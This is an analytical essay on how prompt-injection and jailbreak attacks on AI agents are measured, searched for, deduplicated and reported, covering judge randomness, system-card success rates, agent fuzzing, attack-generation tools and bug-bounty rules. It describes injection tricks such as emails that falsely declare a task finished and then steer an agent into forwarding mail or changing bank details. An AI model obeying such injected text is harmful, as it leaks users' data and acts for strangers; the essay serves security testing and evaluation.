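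Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the judge's randomness, and their results point to that explanation, although the paper also presents the fall as a sign that jailbreaks work less consistently than published rates suggest. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict each time, the success rate was identical with one verdict and with ten. If the target model had written a new answer for each verdict, some of those answers would probably have been harmless, and the rate would have fallen even with a consistent judge. The ten verdicts therefore seem to have been on the same answer.

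The judge's temperature had the largest effect in this part of the study. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for an attack spread over several conversation turns under the ten-verdict rule. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which says the higher temperature inflates success rates. A fall makes sense, because an erratic judge can easily give a borderline answer one harmful verdict but will rarely give it ten.

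The lower number is not necessarily more accurate. If every answer really is harmful, the true success rate is 100%. If the judge recognises harm 95% of the time, independently on each reading, then relying on one verdict gives a rate of 95%, while requiring ten out of ten gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Requiring unanimity removes most random false alarms but also discards many real successes. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would reduce both kinds of random error, at least if the judge is right more often than not.

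Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more repeatable but no more accurate, because a judge that misreads an answer is likely to misread it again. Hosted models can still vary at this setting. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero, and found exact matches 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also cite a 2026 study by Schwinn and colleagues, in which model judges assessing adversarial attacks did only slightly better than chance on average.

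The experiments were also small. The results section mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, with five random seeds for each attack, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000 prompts. With ten prompts and five seeds, each combination would have 50 runs, and a rate of 80% would have a Wilson interval of about 67% to 89%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because runs on the same prompt tend to give similar results. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one can't raise the rate, but the size of the fall could be quite different on other prompts. The researchers also warn that commercial models with more safety training may behave differently.

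### Why more samples reveal more failures

One month earlier, Luo and Gowda (2026) reached what seemed to be the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. They found that judging a single output makes models look safer than they are. They took harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the public collection that Monteuuis and colleagues also used, and sampled one to five outputs per request from small models, including two from the Qwen family. They counted a request as successful if any of its outputs looked harmful.

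The success rate rose as Luo and Gowda took more outputs per request, with most of the increase between one and three. They conclude that three is a good compromise between cost and coverage.

Some of this result follows from counting any success, because another output can then turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. The levelling off is also expected when success rates vary between requests. A request with a 60% rate will show a success within three outputs 94% of the time, so a fourth and fifth add little. A request with a 1% rate will show one only 3% of the time within three outputs and 5% within five. In both cases, someone who stops at five will usually see no new successes after the third output and may conclude that there are none left to find. The recommendation of three is therefore reasonable for finding common flaws but could leave most of the rare ones undiscovered.

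Rare failures matter more as models improve. For Gemma, one of the better-defended models in the study, only about 2% of cases counted as successes, even with three outputs each. Luo and Gowda analysed four successful outputs from it, so one more or one fewer would have changed the count by a quarter. They observe that better safety training makes a model harder to evaluate because the evidence becomes sparse and unstable.

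Taking more outputs also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs as harmful will raise at least one false alarm in about 10% of cases with five harmless outputs. Luo and Gowda used simple rules to detect refusals and harmful or instruction-like content, and they acknowledge that such judges are imperfect. Part of the rise in their success rate could come from false alarms, though they don't report how much.

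The two papers are compatible because they repeat different parts of the test. Luo and Gowda drew several outputs and checked whether any was harmful. This could only raise their rate, since a single output understates what a model will eventually do under repeated attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues drew several verdicts and required all of them to be harmful, which could only lower the rate because a single verdict from an erratic judge overstates how many answers that judge would call harmful every time. Both effects could appear in the same experiment, with the same model and requests.

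To measure exposure, a tester could sample many outputs from the agent for each request, because the model's outputs vary, and take the majority of several verdicts from the judge on each output, because the verdicts can vary too. The tester would then count the requests with at least one confirmed success.

### Reading a developer's table

Some developers publish success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 showed how the success rate of prompt injection rose with more attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one type of use. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's Llama tools included a benchmark but no results by number of attempts.

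Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives results by number of attempts for the Gray Swan test. Gray Swan built the test with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the 15-attempt figure would have been 38%, so the attacks again seem to have succeeded repeatedly in the same places.

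These rates also depend on how Gray Swan chose the attacks. It took them from a public competition and favoured those that worked on several models. Anthropic warns that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable, because contestants had developed attacks on that model. A model can look worse than its rivals because some of the attacks were developed against it.

The card's table on coding agents shows why both kinds of success rate should be reported together. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts per model. The results below are for models that reason at length before acting, and the last two columns show results with injection probes added.

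| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Without probes, the share of successful attempts was about twelve times lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. The number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded fell much less, from 23 to 13. Both are real improvements, but the second matters more to a customer who faces patient attackers.

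The 0.56% rate for Opus 5 corresponds to about 45 successful attacks. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, the formula would predict at least one success in about 27 of the 40. Attacks succeeded in only 13, so the weakness is concentrated in certain scenarios. The other 27 may still not be safe, because by the rule of three, 200 attempts without a success in a scenario are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

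For Mythos 5, adding probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts but raised the number of scenarios with at least one success from 8 to 11. This increase is more likely due to chance than to probes creating new weaknesses. The shares correspond to about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them, and a few stray successes in new scenarios are enough to raise the count. The card marks the best score in each column and states that this ignores the margin of error.

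Anthropic's results for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface are even more concentrated. Opus 5, with extended reasoning and no probes, had an overall rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts in 14 scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%. An attacker in that scenario would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, compared with about 5% if calculated from the overall rate.

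Unlike real attackers, the attacker in these tests could practise on the test scenarios and make hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing. In the coding test, though, it had practised on earlier models, so an attacker who targeted Opus 5 itself might do better than 0.56%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt-injection tests. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported an improvement in Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

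As success rates approach zero, the size of the test limits what anyone can learn from it. In the browser test where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with all its safeguards, the attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate. But attempts in the same environment can succeed or fail together, as they did in the coding and computer tests. A more cautious estimate counts each environment once, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar environments with a weakness that ten attempts would expose. Anthropic selected the 129 environments itself, so even that limit may not apply to the websites that customers' agents visit.

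## Searching for flaws and deciding which are the same

A tester can measure an attack's success rate only after someone has found it. In conventional software, testers often find flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for something to go wrong. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriGrey* that OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

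A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program does something new, the fuzzer keeps the changed input and builds on it later. The method depends on three things that are easy to get from ordinary programs, but testers of agents have had to find a substitute for each. A crash shows that the fuzzer has found a bug. Code coverage, the share of the program's code that the inputs have run, shows whether the search is still reaching new code. A stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed, helps to group crashes that have the same cause.

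### Violations without a crash

When the bookkeeper's agent forwards a message to a stranger, nothing crashes. The harness carries out a valid tool call, and the agent reports that the job is done.

*FLARE* (2026), a study of fuzzing for systems of several cooperating agents, suggests how much a search for crashes misses. One conventional fuzzer for Python programs found four crashes and another found two. A third fuzzer, which generated realistic user requests, found six. All three missed the 15 failures that the study's own tool traced to agents deviating from their instructions. These were failures at ordinary tasks rather than attacks, but the three fuzzers would have missed a forwarded message in the same way. The conventional fuzzers also produced poor inputs, because changing bytes at random tends to break a message's format and stop the agents from interacting.

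Instead of looking for a crash, testers check what the agent did. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), has agents handle simulated e-mail, bank accounts and travel bookings, and a short program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Such checks are reliable, but someone has to write them in advance. A tester who checks only for mail to outside addresses will miss that the agent also changes bank details at a supplier's request. Fuzzing for crashes takes much less foresight, because a crash is a fault in almost any program.

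Broader checks catch more attacks but are wrong more often. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used rules that raised an alert whenever an agent's behaviour looked dangerous, and 70–90% of the alerts were false. They counted an attack as verified only if untrusted text contained an injected instruction, a dangerous operation followed immediately and the operation succeeded. These criteria filter out coincidences, but they could also exclude attacks in which an agent reads a malicious e-mail and obeys it several steps later.

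### What to use instead of code coverage

Code coverage is useful because each branch in a conventional program usually represents a different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that this link is much weaker in an agent. The coding agent Gemini CLI runs the same code around the model whether it reads a file or overwrites one, although the two actions have very different consequences. The model decides which tool to use, and its decisions don't appear as branches in that code.

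VeriGrey records the sequence of tools that the agent calls, and keeps an injected text for further work if it leads to a new sequence. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues report a 33% gain over a baseline that doesn't use this internal record. Switching off the feedback made VeriGrey clearly less effective, so the tool sequences account for at least part of the gain. Another part probably comes from how VeriGrey rewrites the injected request to look like a necessary step in the user's task, since a model will usually ignore text that is randomly scrambled or unrelated to the task.

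Tool sequences are a coarse measure. The bookkeeper's agent makes the same calls in the same order whether it records the right account number or a criminal's. Including the details of each call separates the two cases, but it also makes every ordinary invoice look new, so the search fills up with meaningless differences. Bhatt and colleagues had a related problem with refusals. An agent that refuses three different harmful requests takes no action each time, and by the usual way of comparing states, 96% of their attempted attacks looked identical.

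Agent testing also lacks a natural total to measure coverage against. A program has a finite number of branches, so a tester who has covered 80% of them knows roughly how much is left, but an agent that can keep calling tools has no such limit. *FLARE* gets round this by defining a set of behaviours for each agent. Many of the agents it tested were so simple, though, that normal use already satisfied basic coverage, so a high score on them is weak evidence of thorough testing.

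*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) instead estimates how well a set of tests covers the requirements in a prompt. It does this using a model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each part of a text influences the processing of other parts. Tests generated this way found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. The faults were in programs that models had written, so the result doesn't directly concern agents under attack. A similar measure might show the bookkeeper's vendor that no test touches the rule about outside mail, but it could not show which of the things a supplier might write remain untested.

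Code coverage is an imperfect guide in conventional testing too. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on fuzzing, 14 of which used coverage to judge a fuzzer, although coverage may correlate only weakly with the number of bugs found.

### How much depends on the random seed

A search involves random choices, such as which earlier attempt to build on, and a lucky choice can make a mediocre method look good. Bhatt and colleagues examined this in January 2026 by adapting Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one and explores further from there. Their target was an agent with 12 tools, built on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

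The algorithm needs a rule for deciding whether a situation is new. Bhatt and colleagues compared a rule that looked only at the names of the tools used with a rule that also considered the details of the calls, their results and the user's messages. They ran each for 90 seconds with five random seeds and counted the alerts:

| Rule | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Average |
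|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full record | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The full record was eight times as productive as tool names with seed 42, but less productive with seed 1337. Without seed 42, both rules average 1.75 alerts, so the whole difference comes from that seed. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed mattered more than the design of the search. That's fair for these ten runs, though they compared only two versions of one algorithm.

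The table counts alerts, most of which were false. The paper reports the same settings and seed again in a later experiment, with 16 alerts and no verified attack, so the run with the most alerts may have produced only false alarms. The experiment shows that the number of alerts is unstable, but not how much the number of real attacks varies from seed to seed.

Several of the paper's other conclusions are based on seed 42 alone. For example, giving the search extra rewards for promising behaviour reduced the alerts from 16 to 1, which Bhatt and colleagues describe as a 94% collapse. But the other four seeds gave between 0 and 4 alerts without extra rewards, so the 16 was the unusual result. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their single-seed results are uncertain. Their averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but they looked at only one ordering of five seeds and advise other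 researchers to check for themselves.

A single run can be misleading in conventional fuzzing too. When Klees and colleagues tested two fuzzers on a program called nm, one run of the older fuzzer found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of the newer found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the median was 400 for the older fuzzer and nearly 1,250 for the newer. Nearly three fifths of the papers they examined seemed to compare single runs.

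Chance affects both the search and the agent being tested, so an e-mail found by the search still needs new trials to measure how often it works.

### Two wordings of one trick

Bhatt and colleagues also ran up to 100 searches with different seeds. Twenty searches were enough to find four types of attack. With 100 searches, they had 54 verified attacks, all of the same four types, and the paper treats the extra attacks as duplicates. It defines a type by what the agent did, such as writing a file or reading a secret. Under a different definition, the 54 attacks might have counted as a dozen distinct tricks, or only one.

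Fuzzers usually group crashes by hashing the list of functions in the stack trace and treating crashes with the same hash as duplicates. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that hashing function names alone tends to group dissimilar crashes together, while adding line numbers separates them more precisely.

Klees and colleagues checked such methods against actual repairs. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes names in compiled programs, then applied every later patch and noted which inputs each one stopped from crashing the program. A popular fuzzer had classed 57,142 crashing inputs as unique based on the code they ran, but nine patches fixed all of them. Stack hashes did better but still split each bug into about 46 groups on average, and about 16% of the hashes for one bug also matched crashes from another. In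 five cases, the only evidence of a bug was a single crash whose hash matched another bug's, so a tester who discarded duplicates would have missed that bug.

An agent's stack trace is no help, because the same functions run whether the agent files an invoice or leaks a message. Testers therefore have to group attacks by something else. Suppose four e-mails work against the bookkeeper's agent:

- E-mail 1 claims that the bookkeeper's task is finished, then asks the agent to forward messages.
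- E-mail 2 makes the same claim and the same request in different words.
- E-mail 3 also asks the agent to forward messages, but presents the request as an entry in a task list.
- E-mail 4 makes the same claim as e-mail 1, then asks for a change to the bank details.

| Grouped by | Groups | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 4 |
| Technique | 1, 2 and 4 / 3 | 2 |
| Violated policy | 1, 2 and 3 / 4 | 2 |
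| Repair, if the vendor adds checks to the harness | 1, 2 and 3 / 4 | 2 |
| Repair, if the vendor trains the model to distrust each technique | 1, 2 and 4 / 3 | 2 |

Grouping flaws by wording is easy and needs no judgement, but the number of flaws counted then depends mainly on how long the tester keeps rephrasing. It makes sense only for an agent that fails on one exact text and not on similar ones.

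Grouping flaws by technique shows the developer which techniques work on the model, and shows the tester which ones nobody has tried yet. But the boundaries between techniques are not clear-cut. One e-mail can combine several, and two careful people may disagree about whether a false claim that a task is finished and a forged task list are the same technique, since both disguise a stranger's request as part of the job.

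Ordinary code can often detect which policy an agent violated, and someone cataloguing flaws probably cares more about this than about how the attacker caused the violation. But policies vary in breadth. A rule against emailing outsiders is narrow enough to be useful for grouping flaws, while a policy of refusing harmful requests would put nearly every jailbreak under the same flaw.

Grouping flaws by repair is closest to conventional practice, since the CVE Program numbers vulnerabilities this way and Klees and colleagues used patches as ground truth. It works well for an agent when the repair is in code. One recipient check stops e-mails 1, 2 and 3 and any further rewording. Grouping is less clear when the repair is retraining, which changes success rates by different amounts. If the success rate of e-mail 1 falls from 20% to 1% and that of e-mail 3 falls from 20% to 12%, it's unclear whether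 one repair has fixed both. The vendor also has to decide whether a report is new before any repair has been made.

As a workable compromise, the vendor can group attacks by repair wherever ordinary code can stop the violation. For all other attacks, it can record the policy and the technique separately and keep the wordings as test cases. The first three e-mails would then count as one flaw that an attacker can exploit with at least two techniques.

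### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

The organisers of the DEF CON event in August 2024 had to settle such questions within two days. The 495 participants prepared 200 reports of flaws in OLMo. A panel drawn from the Allen Institute for AI and the UL Research Institutes judged the reports, and participants received $7,400 of the $10,000 set aside for prizes.

Showing that a model violates its policy requires a written policy. The organisers had therefore prepared a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs, and had deliberately made its claims too ambitious. OLMo was supposed to support all common uses of a language model, and its guard model was supposed to prevent harmful ones. A successful report had to show, with evidence, that a problem was significant and contradicted the model card.

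The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the report gave a proof of concept for a known kind of failure without demonstrating a systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues explain that a single harmful answer may result from a systematic problem or from sampling. Suppose a guard model misses 2 in 100 harmful requests overall. The vendor learns nothing new from one missed request. But if a report shows that the model misses 60 in 100 harmful requests in a particular language, the vendor learns where the model fails and can work on fixing it.

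Many participants came from conventional security, where one working proof of concept is enough, and they were not used to assembling a body of evidence. During the first day, the panel introduced two prize levels, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. The smaller prize kept people interested, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks. At the end of that day, the panel changed the rules again. Jailbreaks no longer qualified for the smaller prize and had to show a more general failure to earn the larger one.

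One participant, a security engineer, went through all these stages. The panel rejected his single prompts, then paid for some of them, then stopped paying, which annoyed him. After several discussions with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations that won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, with the other $350 presumably coming from seven small prizes. McGregor and colleagues believe he needed both the early payments and the stricter rule to get that far. This is one person's experience, but it suggests vendors can teach reporters to supply better evidence.

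A policy researcher instead looked for uses that the model card seemed to permit but shouldn't have. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and amended the model card to exclude legal advice. The problem was a flaw but not a vulnerability, because there was no attacker and the researcher had not bypassed any control.

The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not submit only the failures. Ten harmful answers are strong evidence if they came from 12 attempts and weak evidence if they came from 1,000, and only a complete log distinguishes the two. In spot checks, the panel found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The log covered only the event, however. OLMo is an open model, so a participant could have practised on a private copy and brought only the best prompts. The software also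 gave participants no way to label outputs as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scoring proved more confusing than useful.

The panel's distinction suits a chatbot better than an agent. One bad chatbot answer among thousands may do little harm, but a single forwarded message can harm the bookkeeper. Her vendor would therefore be unwise to reject a report just because the tester had shown only one success.

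The event also shows how much the choice of grouping can matter. Many of the reports reflected the permissive setting that let OLMo override its guard model. These reports may have used dozens of different jailbreak techniques, but a good number of them probably count as one flaw when grouped by repair, because a fixed refusal would have stopped them all.

### Seven thousand attacks and a weaker model

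Developers also need to recognise duplicates when they retrain a model on the attacks their testers found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on more working attacks makes a model more robust.

The search used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one works. Both tools targeted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found at least one working attack for 68.75% of the tasks and 7,132 working attacks in total. RL-Hammer found at least one for 33.39% of the tasks and 4,282 in total.

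He and colleagues then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks using three attack methods that had not been used in training. One method used prewritten injections, while the other two repeatedly rewrote theirs, making up to about 250 attempts per task. The most successful method against each copy hijacked 19 of the 40 tasks for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

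They repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a second training method. The first method rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The second trained it to imitate what it would have done without the injection. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked out of 40, with a third column for attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

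| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks on both models, but its collection produced the weaker model in three of the four set-ups. This is only weak evidence that its collection was worse. If the two collections were equally good and ties were impossible, there would still be about a 31% chance of PISmith's doing worse in at least three of the four set-ups. Three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. On the Llama model, the collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those two set-ups hardly test the effect of size.

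The evidence is therefore mainly the difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The Wilson intervals, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap, and two equally robust models would differ by this much about one time in ten. That estimate assumes the 40 tasks are independent, but all ten tasks set in the messaging program Slack had the same injected goal. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, and they describe the results as a stress test. The training method made more difference than the choice of tool, since PISmith's attacks on Qwen3-4B hijacked 19 tasks after training with rewards but only 5 after training by imitation.

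This is weak evidence that a larger collection does harm. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it produced the most robust model in every set-up. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that the number of working attacks predicts how much a model gains from training on them.

He and colleagues think RL-Hammer and PISmith kept repeating a few techniques. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, it can earn its reward by using it on one task after another. Both tools include a measure to encourage variety, but these measures are based on the text rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacking model satisfied the tool's variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

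PIPETTE groups attacks by technique. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how the attack diverts the agent. This removes names and account numbers, which would otherwise dominate any comparison between two texts. PIPETTE then converts the explanations into lists of numbers and looks for 32 basic techniques that can be combined to approximate them all. When a new attack arrives, another model rates how fully the known techniques explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacking model earns an extra reward of

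success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded version of a known trick earns almost nothing extra, and so does a novel attack that fails.

The researchers used the same rating to measure how well each tool's collection explained a set of attacks the tool had not produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's collection only grew, so it cannot have lost any techniques. Repeated techniques probably displaced rarer ones from the 32 places. The ratings fit the explanation that narrow coverage contributes to the gap, but He and colleagues have not checked them against human judgement and do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. They also chose the number 32 after considering 16 and 64, so PIPETTE can't be used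 to determine how many techniques exist.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* sensibly argues that vendors who boast of testing against thousands of successful attacks should also be able to tell customers how many distinct techniques those attacks used, and how the agent performed against an attacker who had hundreds of attempts.

### Benchmarks or real systems

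He and colleagues could compare their models only because every model faced the same 40 tasks and the same checks. If they had tested each model in a different company's mailbox, a difference of eight tasks might have come from the mailboxes rather than the models.

Some security researchers reply that such results are weak evidence about whether anyone can attack a real system. Their main example is the agents that sort bug reports and review code on GitHub, the site where many developers keep their projects. An outsider can do harm there only if they can start the agent and get text to the model, the model follows that text, and the agent's credentials permit something harmful. A benchmark tends to test mainly whether the model follows the text, with the other conditions assumed. In practice, most of these agents don't start automatically for outsiders, and the default credential works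 only within one project and for a short time.

These critics say that most published attacks on such agents would fail in real use. One team claimed success against four products but demonstrated it on only one. Another team identified hundreds of vulnerable projects by analysing their configuration files, but didn't attack any live project. In a third case, an attack did expose private code, but only because the agent's owner had given the agent a credential that could read everything in the organisation.

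Simulations can also miss attacks that work. In 2023, a researcher showed that a chat program could leak a conversation when the model produced an image link containing the user's data and the program automatically loaded it. According to the critics, no benchmark at the time was detailed enough to include this. In a more recent case, two attempts to extract a credential from a coding agent failed because of restrictions that a simulation might have left out. A third succeeded by a route that the restrictions didn't block. A simulation without the restrictions would have wrongly recorded the first attempt as a success, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the route that worked.

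The critics want researchers to run attacks from beginning to end on real systems, and to publish the exact configuration and the failed attempts. A tester can run these attacks without endangering anyone by creating a temporary project on the real service, using separate accounts for the attacker and the owner, and deleting everything afterwards.

They argue convincingly that a benchmark score shouldn't be treated as a measure of a product's security. Their claim that most published attacks would fail is weaker, because they support it with examples rather than a count. Also, an attack that fails on one configuration may succeed on another where the owner has granted broader permissions. Full runs are a poor way to compare models or measure rare failures, because ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 clean runs, which is easy in a simulation but slow on a live service.

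Researchers can use both benchmarks and tests on real systems. Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with its baseline on AgentDojo, then tried VeriGrey on Gemini CLI and on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and found attacks that the simpler methods had missed. For the bookkeeper's vendor, a benchmark could show whether next month's model follows suppliers' instructions less often than this month's. A test on a copy of a customer's real set-up might reveal that the invoices folder is shared with the supplier, which would let the agent leak messages without sending any mail.

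## Reporting a flaw that the vendor may not be able to repeat

The tester who found the forwarding flaw in the bookkeeper's agent has to convince the vendor that it exists. Anyone on Django's security team could confirm the alias flaw by running the proof of concept once. But the tester's e-mail works only 4% of the time on the vendor engineer's test account, so if the engineer tries it ten times, there is about a two in three chance that it will fail every time. Whether he closes the report or keeps trying depends largely on what the vendor has decided to accept.

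### What vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) used policies published up to August 2025 to examine how 264 companies with substantial AI products handled reports from outsiders. They found that 36% had no public reporting channel, about 40% ran bounty programmes, and the rest took reports without paying for them. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies, but 48% of those that provide models did.

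The researchers also counted how often these policies accepted or excluded particular types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports that describe what an attacker gains, but they differ more on whether to accept reports that name a technique. A tester would therefore do better to report that a stranger can read a customer's mail than to report the same flaw as a prompt injection.

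The numbers are small, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Its policy didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Bounty programmes that accept AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for conventional flaws. Of 33 with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, nine paid more and four paid less.

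Five companies excluded flaws that could not be reproduced, and two excluded flaws that they could not patch. Meta, for example, ruled out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Microsoft accepted a category called adversarial perturbation but described it as an input that leads to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, that description excludes any input that works in only one run out of five. The count of five companies probably understates how much reproducibility matters, because an engineer who can't repeat a flaw may well close the report whatever the policy.

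### Google's reports that staff could not repeat

Google has been unusually open about this difficulty. When Google (2023) extended its bounty programme to generative AI, it accepted prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counted more than 140 reports about generative AI. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounty programmes.

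Staff couldn't reproduce some of the reported flaws, even when the report was well written and included a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently, and further training can make a flaw disappear and later return. When an attempt failed, staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the flaw appeared only about once in a hundred tries.

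Google gave different reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, there may be infinitely many, and it is hard to tell when two are the same. The last is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report each flaw. The company's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, and an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature.

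Google opened a separate bounty programme for AI in October 2025, and press reports differed on whether it covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed them as out of scope. heise online's *Google* listed them among the qualifying flaws if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account. Both reports can be right if Google pays for an attack's effect, whatever the technique. The largest base reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and an injection that only makes the model say something silly earns nothing.

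Reporters must also verify their own findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Skilled researchers can evidently produce reports that satisfy Google. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo where researchers filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000. Google had paid a little over $50,000 in the first year of AI rewards.

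### OpenAI's 50% rule

An earlier version of OpenAI's security bounty rules excluded model safety problems because they were not discrete bugs that someone could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second programme for safety and abuse. It still excludes jailbreaks, but it covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

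The announcement gives no number of trials, and neither do ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which describe the programme's rules in more detail. Both articles use the phrase "consistently reproducible", which sounds stricter than reproducible half the time.

The number matters a great deal. Suppose a report qualifies when at least half of the trials succeed. The table gives the chance that a flaw qualifies, depending on its true success rate:

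| True success rate | 2 trials | 10 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 3% | almost never |
| 40% | 64% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 98% |

With ten trials, a flaw with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of failing to qualify, and one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of qualifying. With 100 trials, the rule separates 40% from 60% very well, but a flaw at exactly 50% still has a roughly even chance of qualifying, however many trials are run. A reporter would need nine successes in ten trials to put the whole 95% confidence interval above 50%.

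If the vendor repeats the test, a flaw with a true success rate of 50% has to qualify twice, which happens only 39% of the time with ten trials in each test. A reporter can also exploit the rule by running several sets of trials and submitting only the best. With three sets of ten, the flaw with a 40% rate would produce at least one qualifying set 75% of the time. OpenAI could prevent this by asking for every attempt, including those made before the reporter settled on a final version of the attack.

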